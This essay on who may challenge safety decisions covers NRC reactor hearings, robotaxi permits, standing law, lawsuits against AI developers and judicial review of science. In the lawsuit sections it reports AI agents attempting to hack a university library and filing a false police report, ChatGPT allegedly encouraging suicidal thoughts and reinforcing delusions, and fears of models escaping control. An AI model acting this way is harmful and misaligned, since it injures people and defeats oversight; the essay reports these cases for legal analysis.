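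So a group worried about radiation and its local bay won a hearing about finance. NRC rules allow this, because a petitioner with standing can raise any admissible contention that could lead the agency to refuse the licence. The contentions that failed may have had some effect too. If a petitioner complains that an application leaves something out, the company can defeat the objection by supplying it. The objection then counts as a loss, even though the application has improved. (The company may have added the material at Long Mott for other reasons, such as questions from the NRC's staff.)

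### How often objections succeed

There seems to be no published count of how often boards admit contentions, or how often an admitted contention changes a licence. The known cases suggest that both are uncommon. In June 2025 a board rejected the latest contentions from five groups opposed to restarting the Palisades plant in Michigan, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Three-judge NRC panel denies latest Palisades challenge* (2025). Holtec's plan for a spent fuel store drew several requests for a hearing. The NRC denied them, and a federal appeals court upheld the denials (Rao, 2024). Citizens' groups did get a hearing on how the operator of Oyster Creek in New Jersey planned to detect corrosion in a safety structure, but they lost and the NRC renewed the licence.

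Environmental groups did better in a dispute over a second round of licence renewals for ageing plants. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants* reports that the NRC revoked renewals it had already approved, after the groups claimed the agency had not sufficiently considered the environmental impact. The institute, which favours nuclear power, accuses the NRC of bowing to public pressure. The groups made a legal argument about what the agency's environmental study covered and didn't have to prove that any reactor was unsafe.

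### The case for strict admission

Until 1989 a petitioner had to state a contention with "reasonable specificity" but did not need evidence for it. Some petitioners copied contentions from disputes over other reactors. Opponents of the Shearon Harris nuclear plant in North Carolina proposed 500 contentions, and the board admitted 60 for the exchange of evidence. The parties negotiated for two years, which delayed the hearing, and then litigated about 10.

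A typical reactor that entered licensing in 1965 took five years and nine months to begin commercial operation, and analysts expected one that entered in 1970 to take more than 12 years. In 1981 the NRC feared that finished plants would stand idle while hearings continued, at a cost of billions of dollars. These figures don't isolate the effect of hearings, since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also raised new safety issues. But the NRC's chief administrative judge agreed that the hearings were inefficient, and in 1989 the commission responded by requiring challengers to provide supporting facts or expert opinion and to show a genuine dispute.

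Law firms that represent the industry still make this argument. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) criticizes long litigation over issues that made little difference to safety or the environment.

### The case against it

The 1989 rule requires petitioners to pay for expertise before they know whether they will get a hearing. They may need an engineer to find a specific error in thousands of pages, and at Long Mott they had about two months to do it. They can't use a hearing to look for evidence, which the NRC has called a "fishing expedition". The commission had already said in 1981 that having fewer resources than the other parties doesn't excuse anyone from the obligations of a hearing. A company that hopes to sell electricity for decades can treat lawyers and engineers as a project cost, while a local group has to raise the money from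 people who gain nothing financially by winning.

B. Paul Cotter, the chief administrative judge in the early 1980s, thought the main problem was timing. Petitioners had to file before the NRC's staff had evaluated the application, so boards were ruling on objections with half the record missing. He wanted objections to be due no earlier than 60 days before the staff's safety report, and judges to have more power to throw out bad ones. This would have screened out weak objections without asking outsiders to do the staff's work first. The commission chose the higher standard of evidence instead.

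### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within a year. The agency began that November by rescinding some of its hearing rules as duplicative or inconsistent with statute, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). In 2026 it loosened the rules for the separate hearings that the law requires for certain licences even if nobody objects.

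The largest change applies to hearing opportunities announced from 3 December 2026. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* describes standard, focused and expedited tracks. The NRC expects to finish standard and focused cases in about 11 to 13.5 months and expedited cases, the simplest, in under six months. The rule doesn't change standing or the basic test for contentions, but petitioners must now name the legal requirement at stake and say whether the application is inadequate or omits something.

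Most hearings used to begin after the staff had finished their review. Hearings will now begin as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said that a contested hearing will never be what holds up the process. The new timing is close to the opposite of what Cotter wanted. A petitioner may have to argue her whole case before the staff publish conclusions that might have supported it.

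She can file a new contention if the staff's review or a change to the application reveals a problem. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the proposed version of the rule, allowed enough time for two full rounds of hearings. But after a set date, a contention that raises a new issue must meet the tougher standard for reopening a closed record, and the NRC intends that only critical issues will meet it. The staff will also stop compiling a hearing file of relevant documents for the parties.

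In response to public comments, the NRC dropped two proposals from the rule. The first would have required petitioners to argue the merits of a contention before the board decided whether to admit it. The second would have required organisations to hire a lawyer to represent them, which would have hurt small groups most. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden* supported faster hearings but objected to the first proposal because it moved work to the start of the case.

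Congress may narrow the hearings further. A Senate bill introduced on 30 September 2026 might require or permit the NRC to remove environmental contentions from them, according to National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review*.

### San Francisco and the driverless taxis

In 2023 Cruise and Waymo were already running driverless cars in San Francisco and wanted permission to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether such cars may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The city could file protests with the commission and send officials to speak, but neither agency needed the city's consent.

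San Francisco asked for a gradual expansion, with more data from the companies. Its best evidence came from the fire department, which by August had recorded 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars got in its way. Cars had blocked engines and driven through emergency tape. In January firefighters had smashed a Cruise car's window to stop it from driving over their hoses. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said the cars were "not ready for prime time".

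The companies answered with crash statistics. Cruise reported that in its first million driverless miles, its cars were the main cause of 92% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo reported no injuries in its first million driverless miles.

These figures didn't address the fire department's concern, because a car can block a fire engine without crashing. A million miles is also far too few to measure deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have about a 99% chance of driving a million miles without a death. The city's evidence was also incomplete, because human drivers block fire engines too, and a count of 55 incidents doesn't show whether driverless cars did it more often per mile.

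The utilities commission approved both applications on 10 August by three votes to one. It found that the companies had met its requirements for driverless passenger services, and relied on the DMV's permits for the safety of the driving itself. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, acknowledged that there wasn't yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers, but thought the cars could make the roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against, first wanted a better explanation of the trouble with emergency crews.

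A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it only the part of the video before the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not told officials about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the crash with federal investigators,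 and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

The suspension only partly vindicated the city. Firefighters had warned that the cars behaved badly in unusual situations where a person would realise something was wrong, and a car that drives on with a woman trapped underneath fits that warning. But none of the 55 incidents led to the suspension, which depended partly on what Cruise told the regulator. Waymo, which had faced the same objections from the city, kept its permits. The fire engine collision and the halving of Cruise's fleet support the city's case more directly.

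San Francisco and other Californian cities still cannot veto driverless services. A bill to give them more control failed in 2024, and that year the state let Waymo expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula despite local objections. A law that took effect in July 2026 gives cities no more say over whether to allow the cars, but it lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule and lets emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area. This addresses part of the fire department's complaint and gives the state a steadier record of violations.

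### When to object, and who can afford to

The Texas group objected before anyone had built the plant, when refusing permission would have protected everyone and wasted the least money. But the group had no operating record to cite, so it had to find faults in the application. San Francisco's firefighters had a record because the cars were already on the streets, but by then residents had already been exposed to them. Regulators can reduce this problem by permitting a small trial first, with agreement beforehand on what would stop it from expanding. San Francisco asked for something close to this.

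The city could afford to object because its firefighters gathered the evidence as part of their work, and it already employed lawyers and transport planners. Waterkeeper had to assemble its case specifically for the hearing. Public money for challengers' experts would help groups like Waterkeeper, but it would also pay for some weak objections, so a board would still need to screen objections.

General-purpose AI models mostly have no licensing stage at which a public hearing could take place. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework only after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The voluntary American scheme for government testing before release gives the public no part in the review.

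Even the NRC's new timetable would be slow for AI. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about two months after publishing its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a six-month hearing on Sol would have ended after its successor was in use. A hearing on a developer's safety framework, or on a particular use such as driverless taxis, could stay relevant for longer.

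## Who may bring a safety dispute to court

Critics of an AI model who have no licensing hearing to join can still go to court, but they must first show that they have legal standing. In the Long Mott reactor case, challengers did so through the presumption that covers people living within 50 miles of a reactor. Critics of an AI model cannot establish standing this way because a model has no neighbours.

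### The federal test in the United States

The American Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". The test in the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) requires a plaintiff to show that:

1. she has suffered an injury or probably will;
2. the defendant caused it or probably will;
3. a court order would probably remedy it.

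A person who brings a safety dispute to court must have a real injury that affects her personally and has already happened or is likely to happen soon. Physical harm and lost money both count, but a sincere belief that the government is breaking the law doesn't.

A company that challenges a rule restricting its own conduct nearly always has standing to sue. Someone who thinks the government regulates another party too loosely has to predict how that party will behave and show that she will be harmed as a result. When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, Anthropic would have had little trouble establishing standing, and the customer that did sue could show that it had lost a service. If the department had done nothing, a person who feared the model would have had to show that the department's inaction was likely to injure her.

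A future injury doesn't have to be very likely if someone has calculated the odds. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenge an exemption for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Estimates of each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the exemption ranged from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000. The group had nearly 500,000 members:

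500,000 / 200,000 = 2.5

500,000 / 129,000 ≈ 3.9

Two to four members would probably get cancer, and the court accepted that as an injury. Soon afterwards, in a case about tyre-pressure monitors, it applied a stricter test that required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm, and the consumer group Public Citizen lost.

Nobody has made a comparable calculation for an AI catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 25%, which is far higher than 1 in 200,000. But his figure is a judgement about the whole technology over no fixed period, and a plaintiff would need evidence that a particular company's conduct is likely to harm her.

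Causation is also difficult for a plaintiff to prove. If she fears that criminals will use a model to attack her bank, her injury depends on decisions by strangers, and federal judges distrust predictions about such decisions. She has a somewhat better argument if she fears that the model will escape its developer's control, because no criminal has to choose to misuse it. She must still show that stopping this developer would reduce her risk even though its competitors would carry on. She may have standing even if everyone else faces the same danger, since the Supreme Court has accepted widely shared injuries if they are concrete enough.

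### The doctors who challenged an abortion drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the abortion drug mifepristone in 2000. In 2016 it extended the drug's use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten, cut the required visits from three to one and let nurse practitioners prescribe it. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the requirement for the remaining visit.

Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion sued the FDA in 2022 over the abortion drug mifepristone. A trial judge in effect ordered the drug off the market, and an appeals court thought the FDA's 2016 and 2021 decisions to loosen restrictions on its use were probably unlawful. In June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not consider whether the FDA had been right about safety.

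The plaintiffs didn't prescribe or use mifepristone, so they had to show that the FDA's decisions injured them in some other way. Each argument they tried could have a counterpart in a dispute over AI.

| Claimed injury | Why the Court rejected it | A similar claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors would have to complete abortions against their consciences | Federal law lets them refuse, and they cited no case of a hospital forcing anyone | An engineer fears having to work on a dangerous model |
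| Treating complications would take time from other patients | The doctors had no evidence of this, and the causal chain was too long | A hospital expects victims of an AI-assisted attack |
| Doctors would face more lawsuits and higher insurance costs | They identified no past example of either | A business expects its cyber insurance to cost more |
| Associations had to spend money on studies, petitions and public education | An organisation can't create standing by paying to oppose something | A nonprofit pays for its own tests of a model |
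| The FDA's poor data made it harder to inform the public | The associations claimed no legal right to the information | A research group says a system card omits too much |
| The drug might injure the doctors' patients | Doctors can't sue for their patients without an injury of their own | A therapist worries about her patients' chatbots |

The doctors' conscience argument came closest to succeeding. The government conceded, and the justices accepted, that being made to act against one's conscience is a real injury. The argument failed because the law already protected the doctors from that injury.

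The argument that extra patients take up doctors' time would probably have failed even with better evidence. The Supreme Court reasoned that if extra patients gave doctors standing, a doctor who treats asthma could challenge weaker pollution limits, and firefighters could challenge looser building codes. This rule excludes many of the people who notice a hazard first. An emergency doctor who sees three patients with the same chatbot delusion has a strong claim to be heard, but her extra work doesn't give her standing to contest a safety regulation.

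An organisation can sue if the defendant directly interferes with its work. In a 1982 case, a housing charity was allowed to sue a landlord who had lied to its black employees about vacant flats, because the lies damaged its counselling service. By the same logic, a nonprofit could probably sue if an AI agent corrupted a database that the nonprofit uses to help people.

The justices also rejected the suggestion that somebody must have standing to sue. If nobody does, they said, the dispute may be one for Congress and the president to resolve.

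### Individual concern in the European Union

Under the EU's treaties, a person or company to whom an EU decision is addressed can ask the EU courts to annul it, normally within two months. Anyone else must usually show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to them. To be of direct concern, the decision must change their legal position and leave no real choice to whoever carries it out.

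The Court of Justice defined individual concern in 1963. The European Commission had refused to let West Germany lower its customs duty on imported clementines, and Plaumann, an importer, sued. The judges ruled that Plaumann could challenge the decision only if some characteristic or circumstance set it apart from everyone else, as though the decision had been addressed to it. Importing clementines wasn't enough, because anybody could enter the trade.

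This makes it harder to sue over a danger that many people share. In 2021 the Court turned away families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji who argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. Climate change might affect each family differently, but the judges didn't think this singled any of them out. An American court might also have turned them away, but it would have needed a different reason.

Since 2009, challengers have not had to show individual concern to contest some general rules that take effect without further measures. This could help a developer if the Commission lowered the amount of training computation at which a model counts as a systemic risk, because the developer would immediately have new duties. If the Commission raised the amount, a member of the public might be in more danger, but her legal position would not change.

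If the Commission fines a developer or orders it to restrict a model, the developer doesn't need any of these exceptions, because the decision is addressed to it. A parent who thinks the Commission should have ordered a recall has no such decision to contest. She may be able to challenge a national regulator in her own country's courts, which have their own standing rules, but national regulators don't oversee general-purpose models.

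### The environmental exception

Environmental groups have a way to avoid the *Plaumann* test. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, gives the public rights to information, participation and access to justice in environmental matters. To comply with it, the EU lets certain nonprofits ask an EU institution to review its own decision. A group must be independent, have environmental protection as its main aim and have existed for more than two years. It normally has eight weeks to make the request, and the institution has 16 weeks to answer. A group dissatisfied with the answer can challenge it in court, because the answer is addressed to the group.

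Since April 2023, other members of the public have been able to use this procedure. They must either have the support of at least 4,000 people from five or more member states, including at least 250 from each of the five, or show that the decision impairs their own rights and affects them more than the general public.

The German group Testbiotech used the procedure to challenge the approval of a genetically modified soybean. It lost, but the judges examined its arguments about the Commission's risk assessment. Under the *Plaumann* test, they probably would not have heard those arguments.

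Most AI decisions fall outside the procedure because the request must allege a breach of environmental law. The legal definition is broad, covering laws that serve the EU's environmental policy, whose aims include protecting human health. A group might use the procedure if a decision about a model broke rules on energy use or pollution, but it would struggle to show that a rule about jailbreaks, loss of control or help with building weapons is environmental law.

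### The suit to freeze AI models

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits sued five AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business.

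Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the groups want an immediate order against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* adds that the order would also ban work on AI that improves itself without human oversight.

They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general also used to sue OpenAI four days later. They argue that the companies' conduct violates California's policies of developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. They also cite a California law that bars developers from using the defence that their AI acted autonomously.

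The plaintiffs' evidence combines the companies' own warnings with recent incidents. Anthropic, for example, told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. The incidents include an AI agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and another agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. These are concrete events, but they happened to other people. According to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*, the plaintiffs' own injury is that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms.

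This injury would almost certainly not establish standing in federal court. The associations in the mifepristone case also said they had spent money on their opposition that they needed for other things, and the Supreme Court replied that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

California's courts don't have to follow that decision, but the state has its own restriction. Until 2004 anybody could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf. Voters then limited private suits to people who have lost money or property because of the unfair conduct. In 2023 California's Supreme Court decided how this limit applies to organisations, in a dispute between the California Medical Association and the insurer Aetna. The association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an Aetna policy that it thought was harming doctors and patients. The court ruled that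 the staff time could count as a loss, because the policy threatened the association's existing mission and the work was separate from preparing the lawsuit.

The four nonprofits therefore have a reasonable chance of establishing standing in California with almost the same injury that was not enough in Washington. They will need records of what they spent, what they gave up and why. Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, might be able to show that AI agents drew it away from other work. That may be harder for the Alliance for Secure AI, since opposing dangerous AI is its normal work. If the companies moved the case to federal court and that court found no standing, it would normally have to send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it.

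Even if the groups had standing, a judge would still have to decide whether developing more capable models is an unfair practice, and how to tell whether a new model is more capable than the last. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, which suggests the parties could argue a great deal about that comparison.

When the groups sued, Meta declined to comment and the other companies didn't immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Soon afterwards, Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reported that the suit had not yet changed anything for users.

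In *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, reprinted by Today Headline, a Hawaii resident describes asking a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate its safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, and defendants in later cases seem likely to argue the same. California judges can similarly refuse to settle complicated economic policy under the Unfair Competition Law.

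Some plaintiffs have sued over both a feared catastrophe and an injury they had already suffered. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* describes a federal class action that accused OpenAI of taking people's private data. The plaintiffs asked the court to freeze commercial access to the company's products, and further development of them, until, among other things, an independent council could approve their uses. But federal plaintiffs need standing for each remedy they request. Someone whose data a company took can ask for compensation and for the taking to stop, but that injury doesn't give her standing to demand protection from human extinction.

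State governments can enforce their consumer laws without having lost money themselves. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states that sued in October also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Hindustan Times reported in November that the judge had not yet ruled on Florida's request.

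### People who have already been harmed

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in California that November, four over suicides and three over damage that the plaintiffs said ChatGPT had done to their mental health.

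The plaintiff doesn't have to be a customer. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her.

These plaintiffs have little difficulty with standing, since a death or an illness is an injury. They still have to prove that OpenAI is legally responsible, and they mostly rely on negligence and product liability. For negligence, they must show that the company was less careful than a reasonable company would have been and that this caused the harm. Product liability can apply even if the company was careful, but they must show that the product had a defect, such as a dangerous design or an inadequate warning.

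California has two tests for a dangerous design. Under the first, the jury asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury then considers how serious and likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was practical. The second test puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas the farm workers who opposed 2,4,5-T had to supply the proof themselves.

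A chatbot company sued for product liability may argue that it offers a service or speech, not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. The ruling allowed the claims only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

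An injured plaintiff can also demand internal documents and question employees under oath, so she may see a safety evaluation that an embedded assessor never thought to request. The public may still learn little, because the judge can keep trade secrets confidential and the parties may settle before much is disclosed.

If a case reaches a verdict, the jury decides whether a particular design or decision made the company liable for a particular injury. In California, nine of the 12 jurors must agree, and they need only find the claim more likely true than not. They don't decide whether the model is safe for everyone else, whether it belongs below a threshold, or whether the company may release its next model. A verdict for OpenAI may not show that its design was safe, because the jurors might have concluded that something else caused the death. A company that loses can pay damages and keep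 selling the product unless a judge orders a change.

A new EU directive on product liability will soon give injured Europeans a similar route to court. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, and a court can presume a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

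### Whether more people should be able to sue

A regulated company can challenge a safety decision before it takes effect, and injured people can sue afterwards, but people who are merely at risk often can't sue at all. A developer can take an agency to court for wrongly restricting its model, while an agency that wrongly leaves a dangerous model alone may never have to defend that decision before a judge. This may make regulators more lenient, since even an official who wants to be impartial has a reason to prefer the mistake that is less likely to be challenged in court.

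Compensation is also a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is larger than the company. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's planned share offering could value it at about $1.4 trillion. Suppose, with invented risk figures, that a company of that size has a 1% chance of causing $14 trillion of damage:

Expected damage: 1% × $14 trillion = $140 billion

Expected loss to the company: 1% × $1.4 trillion = $14 billion

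The company can't lose more than it is worth, so the threat of lawsuits reflects only a tenth of the danger. It doesn't reflect the risk of everybody dying at all, because nobody would be left to sue.

Judges have several reasons to limit who can sue. When a catastrophe is only predicted, they may have to choose between rival forecasts instead of examining the facts of an injury that has happened. Outsiders might also win an order opposed by the people it affects most, such as patients who rely on a drug or programmers who rely on a model. And companies could use looser rules to attack their competitors in court.

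The Supreme Court preferred to leave broad objections to elected politicians, who can weigh many interests at once. The Hawaii plaintiff had already gone to the legislature, where his proposals for a state AI safety office failed early. But politics can change faster than standing rules. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that the Democrats had just won back Congress and were stressing the need to regulate AI.

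A state could let outside groups sue a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, without asking judges how much risk of extinction is acceptable. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can bring such a suit. If outside groups could sue, the Midas Project could have asked a judge to decide what OpenAI's framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex, instead of depending on an attorney general who wouldn't say whether he was investigating. This change wouldn't help people who think the frameworks are too weak.

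## How judges and appeal boards review a scientific finding

A challenger with standing still has to persuade judges who usually know less about the science than the experts she thinks are wrong. The standard of review determines how closely the judges examine the finding. Judges applying the most deferential standard ask only whether the decision was plainly wrong, while those applying the least deferential hear the witnesses and decide the scientific question themselves.

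### Deference: the fields next to Georgina Downs

Georgina Downs was 11 when she was first exposed to pesticides from the fields beside her family's garden in England. She fell ill and came to believe the spray was the cause. In 2004 she sued the environment secretary, arguing that the government's system for approving pesticides didn't protect people who live next to sprayed fields.

For each product, officials compared an acceptable level of exposure with an estimate of how much pesticide would reach a bystander. To set the acceptable level, scientists took the highest dose that caused no observed harm in laboratory animals and divided it by 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. The estimate came mainly from a 1983 trial in which people stood eight metres from a sprayer while it passed once, spraying dye.

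Downs's film showed the sprayer passing less than a metre from her garden. The government's own later work found that skin exposure at one metre was about eight times the level at eight metres. For one fungicide, Dithianon Flowable, its calculations put exposure at eight metres at roughly 30 times the acceptable level, or 30/100 of the highest dose that had done animals no observed harm. If exposure at one metre was eight times as high, the result is:

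8 × 30/100 = 2.4

In the worst case, a neighbour at that distance could have received more than twice the dose found harmless in animals, which would have eliminated the whole safety margin. The government changed the product's conditions of approval in 2004.

A minister asked the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent expert body, to review the science. In 2005 the commission reported "serious concerns" about the exposure model and recommended a new one, along with five-metre unsprayed strips beside homes. The Advisory Committee on Pesticides, which had rejected the farm workers' case against 2,4,5-T, disagreed. It thought the model was extremely unlikely to underestimate anyone's daily exposure by a factor of ten or more, and the government sided with the committee.

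In the High Court's *Downs v Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2008), Mr Justice Collins declined to choose between the two groups of experts, and said Downs would have lost if their disagreement had been her only argument. But he found "solid evidence" that residents had suffered harm from pesticides. He relied on Downs's own illness, her films of other residents and official incident reports. In one year, a government panel had received 62 allegations of ill health from pesticides and classed one as confirmed and 14 as likely.

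EU law required that an approved pesticide have no harmful effect on human health. Officials did not consider skin and eye irritation when they set the exposure limit, because warnings on the label were supposed to deal with it. Collins pointed out that a label does not protect people who live near where the pesticide is sprayed, and he ordered the government to reconsider its policy.

The government appealed and won in *Secretary of State for Environment, Food & Rural Affairs v Downs* (2009). In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Sullivan asked whether the government had made a "manifest error", which he said was hard to establish in a technical field. Eminent scientists disagreed about the model, so the government had not plainly erred by following some of them. The law required a "suitable" model if one was available, and he thought a flawed model could be suitable while scientists developed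 a better one. Collins had wrongly substituted his own view of the evidence for the government's. The pesticides committee had already considered the films and incident reports and was not persuaded. Even the Royal Commission had said only that a link between spraying and chronic illness was plausible.

Sullivan's main point was that Downs had already put her criticisms to the Royal Commission, and he saw no basis for going further than it had. He also mentioned her lack of scientific or medical qualifications, which The Ecologist's *Georgina Downs takes pesticide case to European courts* reports as the reason the appeal judges refused to consider her evidence.

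Under this standard, disagreement among experts helps the government. The pesticide law required officials to establish that a product was harmless, but to win in court Downs had to show that they had no tenable grounds for thinking so. She had found real weaknesses, and the government had agreed to review the model, but that wasn't enough to make the existing approvals unlawful.

### Review of reasoning: titanium dioxide

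EU judges also look for manifest errors, but they can examine the experts' reasoning quite closely. In 2016 France proposed that the EU classify titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys, as a carcinogen when inhaled. The following year the Committee for Risk Assessment, an expert committee at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), supported a weaker classification, as a suspected carcinogen. The European Commission adopted that classification for powders containing at least 1% of particles no more than 10 micrometres across. Manufacturers, importers, users and suppliers of the pigment sued.

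The committee had relied heavily on the Heinrich study, in which rats that breathed titanium dioxide dust developed lung tumours. A rat's lungs can clear only so much dust. If they are badly overloaded, the tumours may be due more to the amount of dust than to titanium dioxide itself. The committee therefore had to estimate how full of dust the rats' lungs had been.

It used the Morrow calculation, which compares the volume of dust in the lungs with the volume of the cells that remove it. On Morrow's hypothesis, removal begins to slow when dust takes up about 6% of the cells' volume and stops at about 60%. Researchers weigh the dust, so the committee had to convert its weight to a volume:

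volume = mass / density

The calculation used the standard density of titanium dioxide particles, about 4.3 grams per cubic centimetre. But the tiny particles in the study tend to clump together with gaps between them, so a clump is less dense than a solid particle and the same weight of dust takes up more room. If the standard density gave a load of 40%, say, and the clumps were half as dense, the true load would be 80%. Lungs clear dust slowly at the lower load but have stopped clearing it at the higher one.

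In *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), the General Court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide as a carcinogen. The judges held that the committee had not properly considered particle density. *Titanium dioxide*, a note by the law firm ALTIUS, explains that this made the study too unreliable to support the classification. The judges' second reason was that the classification can cover only a substance with an "intrinsic property to cause cancer", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022).

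France and the Commission appealed to the higher court, the Court of Justice. Advocate General Ćapeta, that court's independent legal adviser in the case, thought the General Court had simply disagreed with the experts. According to Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide the Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification*, she sympathised with the complaint that the committee hadn't clearly explained why it used the standard density when it knew about clumping. But she argued that a poor explanation doesn't prove the experts overlooked something.

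The judges accepted half of her argument. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025) summarises their decision of 1 August 2025. They held that the General Court should not have decided for itself whether the density value was appropriate, because that requires a scientific assessment. But it was entitled to find that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors, so the annulment stood. The Court of Justice did not need to rule on the second reason. Bergeson & Campbell, an American law firm, quotes the sentence in which the judges distinguish choosing a density from checking what the committee considered.

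A judge can make that check without knowing the right density. She can see which value the committee used and that it knew the particles clumped, then look for where it dealt with the discrepancy. The committee might have justified its conclusion by calculating the load at several densities, or by explaining why clumping made little difference. Ćapeta's objection has some force, since experts may consider a problem but describe their reasoning badly. But an outsider can't tell an unexplained judgement from an oversight, and writing down the reason would have taken the committee very little effort.

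The annulment removed the classification without a finding that the powder was safe. An EU regulation that the General Court annuls normally stays in force while an appeal is pending, so the classification lasted until 2025, nine years after France's proposal.

The challengers all came from the regulated industry. Krajewski notes in *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* that, because the EU has strict rules on standing, its judges mainly see scientific information from the regulated industries. They are therefore more likely to hear that an agency was too cautious than that it was too lenient.

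### Specialist review: ECHA's Board of Appeal

Some disputes with the European Chemicals Agency go first to its Board of Appeal, which is part of the agency but decides independently. A panel has three members, including at least one lawyer and one technically qualified member. The technical member needs a university degree and substantial experience in assessing the hazards of chemicals, people's exposure to them or ways of managing the risk. Members serve for five years, renewable once, and can't do other work for the agency.

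Krajewski explains that a reviewer's background matters because specialists know things they can't easily put into words for a generalist. A judge may therefore be unable to tell whether a well-written technical argument is sound. A reviewer with some specialist knowledge, such as a toxicologist, can form her own opinion before deciding how far to defer. She will still have to defer sometimes, because she can't master every field, but she can better explain when and why she does.

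A company can appeal within three months against a decision addressed to it. Anyone else must show that the decision is of direct and individual concern to them, the same test that keeps most of the public out of the EU's courts. The board hears appeals over the registration of chemicals, the sharing of test data between companies and demands for further tests. It can't hear a challenge to a classification, so the titanium dioxide companies had to go to court. It also can't review decisions to restrict a chemical or to list it as a substance of very high concern.

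An appeal suspends the agency's decision until the board rules. The board can then annul the decision, send it back or make any decision the agency could have made. The losing side can go to the General Court.

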